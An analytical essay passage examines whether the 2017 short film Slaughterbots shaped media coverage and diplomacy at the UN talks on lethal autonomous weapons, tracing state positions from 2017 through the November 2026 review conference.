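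Russell's claim is plausible. Picture editors had lacked a recognisable image of an autonomous weapon that wasn't a metal skeleton, and the film gave them one. Common Dreams, for example, used a still from it, but that article was about the film. A better test would be whether the images used with articles on autonomous weapons that do not mention *Slaughterbots* changed after 2017. Russell gave no figures for this, and he was describing the success of his own project.

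Some sites still used the older story of Skynet and the Terminator. On 16 November InfoWars reported Russell's views under a headline about "Skynet Killer-Robots", attaching his name to the idea he was trying to get rid of. Three days later the technology site Hot Hardware announced that, according to the UN's autonomous weapons chief, killer Skynet robots would not rule over humans. Wareham's list includes both headlines. Another site, TNW, recommended the film by saying that it made *The Terminator* look like a Disney film, which suggests that some journalists saw it as a scarier example of the same genre.

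It is harder still to tell whether the film changed anyone's opinion of the weapons. Russell cites a poll in which 61 percent of adults across 28 countries favoured a ban, but he does not credit the film with that result, and a single poll could not show that the film caused it. People who already disliked the idea of killer robots may also have been the most likely to watch and share the film. To separate the film's effect from existing opinions, a researcher would have to show it to some people and not to others, then ask both groups the same questions.

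## What the film changed in the debate

The expert talks ended on Friday 17 November 2017 with a recommendation to hold more talks. A week later the annual meeting of CCW members accepted it and gave the experts ten days of meetings in 2018, five in April and five in August. It did not authorise treaty negotiations. The Campaign had asked for at least four weeks of meetings, as a step towards negotiating a ban by the end of 2019, and Wareham wrote that the Campaign regretted the decision's "lack of urgency".

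The timetable for 2018 gives no sign that the film convinced delegates the matter was urgent. The ten days of meetings matched the two weeks that CCW members had allowed the group when they set it up in December 2016, one of which it lost because of the unpaid dues. The topics were also unchanged. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson 2017) reported Gill's explanation that states were rolling over the mandate, not renegotiating it. Few governments asked for longer meetings, mainly because of the cost. After the Campaign complained of a "lost year", four officeholders of the convention tried to bring the first session of 2018 forward to February, but in January Gill announced that it would be in April.

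Most of the states that spoke wanted some concrete result. France and Germany had proposed a legally non-binding political declaration, and several European countries liked the idea. China, Japan, Latvia, South Korea, Russia and the United States wanted no outcome yet, arguing that nobody knew exactly what the talks were about. Russia said it was still early days, and the United States said states could not yet try to define the weapons. China suggested that some delegates were talking about unicorns while others talked about zebras and donkeys. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of these six could have blocked negotiations, so the film would have had to persuade all of them.

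### Brazil, Iraq and Uganda

The number of states supporting a ban rose from 19 to 22 that week, as Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined. Wareham dates the first two calls to 13 November, the day of the screening, so the film might seem to have prompted them.

The order of events that day makes this very unlikely. According to the speaker log in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017), Brazil took the floor at 12:49 and Iraq at 13:01, and the session closed just before 13:08. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had invited delegates to its side event at 13:00, in a different room. Brazil announced its position before the side event's scheduled start. Iraq spoke just after it, but its delegate was still in the main session and could not have been watching the film.

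Even a diplomat who had watched the film online earlier that morning would have had to get a government to change its national position before lunch. The statements by Brazil and Iraq don't suggest that the film influenced them either. Acheson reported Brazil's argument that there was now "enough critical mass" for a legally binding instrument, which refers to how many states wanted one. Iraq did mention proliferation and an arms race, as several others did that morning, and it asked that a ban leave peaceful uses of the technology alone.

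Uganda is the only one of the three that the screening could have influenced. It spoke on Thursday 16 November, according to Reaching Critical Will, although Wareham's list gives the following day. Its delegate asked why states were not listening to the panellists, and argued that they now had enough information to ban the weapons. Russell was one of those panellists, so he may have helped to persuade Uganda, but the delegate was referring to the experts' official presentations, not to a film shown at a lunchtime event. Uganda also warned that armies would develop and test the weapons if states failed to agree on a ban. In Acheson's paraphrase, it questioned where they were most likely to do so "given the way the world operates today".

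A bigger change came on the same Monday, also before the screening, when the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, came out in favour of a legally binding instrument. Venezuela delivered the statement shortly after half past ten in the morning, and the bloc had submitted a working paper before the meeting opened. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* gave this announcement most of the credit for a majority of states now wanting new law.

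More countries called for a ban at the next session, in April 2018. Davey counted 26, including Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti for the first time, and described the meeting as taking place "in the wake of this growing pressure". In his account, that pressure included the film, the researchers' letters to their governments and two protests that spring. In one, more than 3,100 Google employees objected to their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the other, Walsh led a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university planning an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. Over 50 researchers joined, and in less than a week KAIST promised not to work on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

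The boycott's effect is much easier to assess than the film's, because the boycott made one demand of one institution, which gave way within days. Nobody can trace the film's effect as directly, since tens of millions of people may have watched it and any government it reached was also hearing from its own scientists and from other states. Clear evidence would be a government citing the film to explain a change of policy. Acheson's detailed account of the Thursday debate, in which 35 countries spoke about what to do next, records no government doing so.

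### A ban on small weapons only

Russell had argued since 2015 that small, cheap drones could become weapons of mass destruction. The film made this the best-known argument for a ban, and the idea later led to a different sort of treaty proposal.

In late 2019 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI, invited a small group of people for and against autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, among them AI researchers and experts from the military, arms control and diplomacy. Russell wrote that the group seemed to be making no progress until it began to consider compromises. One was to ban only small autonomous weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge.

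A precedent for banning only small weapons dates from the 1860s, when a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body. Russian diplomats realised that it could start an arms race and called a conference, which produced the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The declaration banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams, and Russell says that armies still keep to this limit, at least approximately. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would eliminate swarms of small drones, while the major powers could go on developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft without fearing that a rival was secretly ahead.

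The proposal makes sense only to someone who accepts the film's view of the danger. A weapon's size matters if the main fear is that one person could launch a million of them. If the problem is instead that autonomous weapons kill the wrong people by mistake, or that no machine should decide to kill anyone, then a robotic tank is at least as bad as a palm-sized drone.

Russell thought such a treaty would be better than nothing but far from ideal, because governments would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit as they competed to make cheaper and more agile weapons, and a black market would probably appear. He thought the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they are morally simple. The chemical ban even forbids soldiers to use irritants that police in many countries may use.

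The choice of limit would also matter. Russell gives no figure for the group's proposal. A treaty that set a minimum of 400 grams of explosive would rule out the three-gram charge that he thought could kill a person at close range. But it would allow the Kargu-2, the Turkish drone from the Libyan war, which carries about 1.4 kilograms. Russell and FLI were using that drone to show that the danger was real.

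### The sequel

On 30 November 2021, shortly before the CCW's next five-yearly review conference, FLI released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in which the weapons have spread from armies to anybody who wants to attack a particular person or group. FLI called for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons from targeting people, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had recommended, rather than a limit on the weapons' size. The treaty would cover a large robotic tank that fires at soldiers as well as a tiny drone.

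The Future of Life Institute also answered its critics in a 2021 press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts*. It recalled that some people had called the first film "unrealistic and technically unfeasible". It said that such weapons had since been used on the battlefield, and that similar, easily made ones were in development.

This answers the critics who thought nobody could build the drone, but not Scharre's doubts about mass production and defences, which one disputed attack in Libya could not settle. Tegmark nevertheless repeated the first film's central claim in the same press release, warning that "cheap weapons of mass destruction" might soon be available to anyone who wanted them.

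By 2021, FLI was working closely with established campaigners. In *Special Newsletter*, Jones (2021) asked FLI's readers to sign an Amnesty International petition and announced a panel discussion with Russell, Tegmark, Maya Brehm of the ICRC, and Richard Moyes, who had spoken at the 2017 side event.

Russell's argument was spreading in Britain too. In his BBC Reith Lectures, he estimated that small autonomous weapons might cost $5 to $10 each, so the price of one F-35 fighter would buy 20 million. He said that allowing their mass production would be "like selling nuclear weapons in Tesco". UNA-UK, a British association supporting the United Nations, quoted the passage next to an appeal for readers to act.

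### From the failure of 2021 to a deadline in 2028

Even so, the review conference of December 2021 ended without an agreement to negotiate. Russell blamed the United States and Russia, which had together blocked any discussion of a legally binding instrument, with some support from Britain, Israel and Australia. The United States wanted a non-binding code of conduct instead, and American and British delegates generally kept arguing that accurate machines would spare civilians.

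He predicted that diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block a decision. But the expert group continued its work in Geneva, and Brazil chaired it in 2022 and 2023. Brazil (2025) told CCW members that it still wanted a legally binding instrument.

The group finished its latest three-year assignment early on 5 September 2026. Its final report described what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and included restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch thought this was enough to start negotiations on, but criticised changes that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on. The final text no longer mentioned the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable and reliable. By then 76 states supported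 moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

By 2026 the film's warning about mass destruction had become common among campaigners, but the restrictions diplomats were drafting were based on the older argument about human control and the laws of war. As Human Rights Watch describes them, these restrictions don't single out small weapons or swarms.

The next review conference met in Geneva in the third week of November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations. Halfway through the week the Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, announced the latest count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

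Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) relayed Politico's account of the rest of the week in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Russia blocked formal negotiations and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations carried on informally. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and voluntary parts. In the final hours, Brazil, Ireland and other supporters of a treaty softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

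At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise. States will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

People who had wanted a treaty disagreed about how bad this was. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a media release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Tegmark, quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), said that states had agreed it was enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". The 2017 mandate only let the experts discuss the weapons, so a mandate to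 draft something is progress, but the draft may be the kind of voluntary document that France and Germany were already proposing in 2017.

### Why support grew

The counts of 22 states in 2017 and 98 in 2026 measure different things. The 22 wanted a ban, while the 98 wanted a legally binding instrument, which might restrict the weapons without banning all of them. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than 100 members, had already asked for such an instrument on the morning of the screening. A bloc's statement commits its members less than their own statements do, so individual support probably did grow, though by less than the difference between the two counts.

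War is the most likely cause of that growth. NPR's report traced the recent concern to Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and cited a UN finding that drones had caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan that year. Most of these drones still have human operators, but governments have seen what cheap flying weapons do to civilians. Before the conference, the ICRC, the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo XIV had also called for binding rules, and all three have more influence with foreign ministries than a film does.

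The seven countries that Stanciuc names as blocking or resisting binding rules in 2026 had all opposed a ban or any concrete action in November 2017, when several of them said it was too early. By 2026 it was no longer too early, since Russia and Ukraine were testing autonomous drones against each other and the Pentagon had just set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, but the countries had not changed sides. This suggests that timing was never their main reason. The film set out to show that the weapons were close, and the governments that most needed persuading may have opposed a treaty because they also thought the weapons were close.
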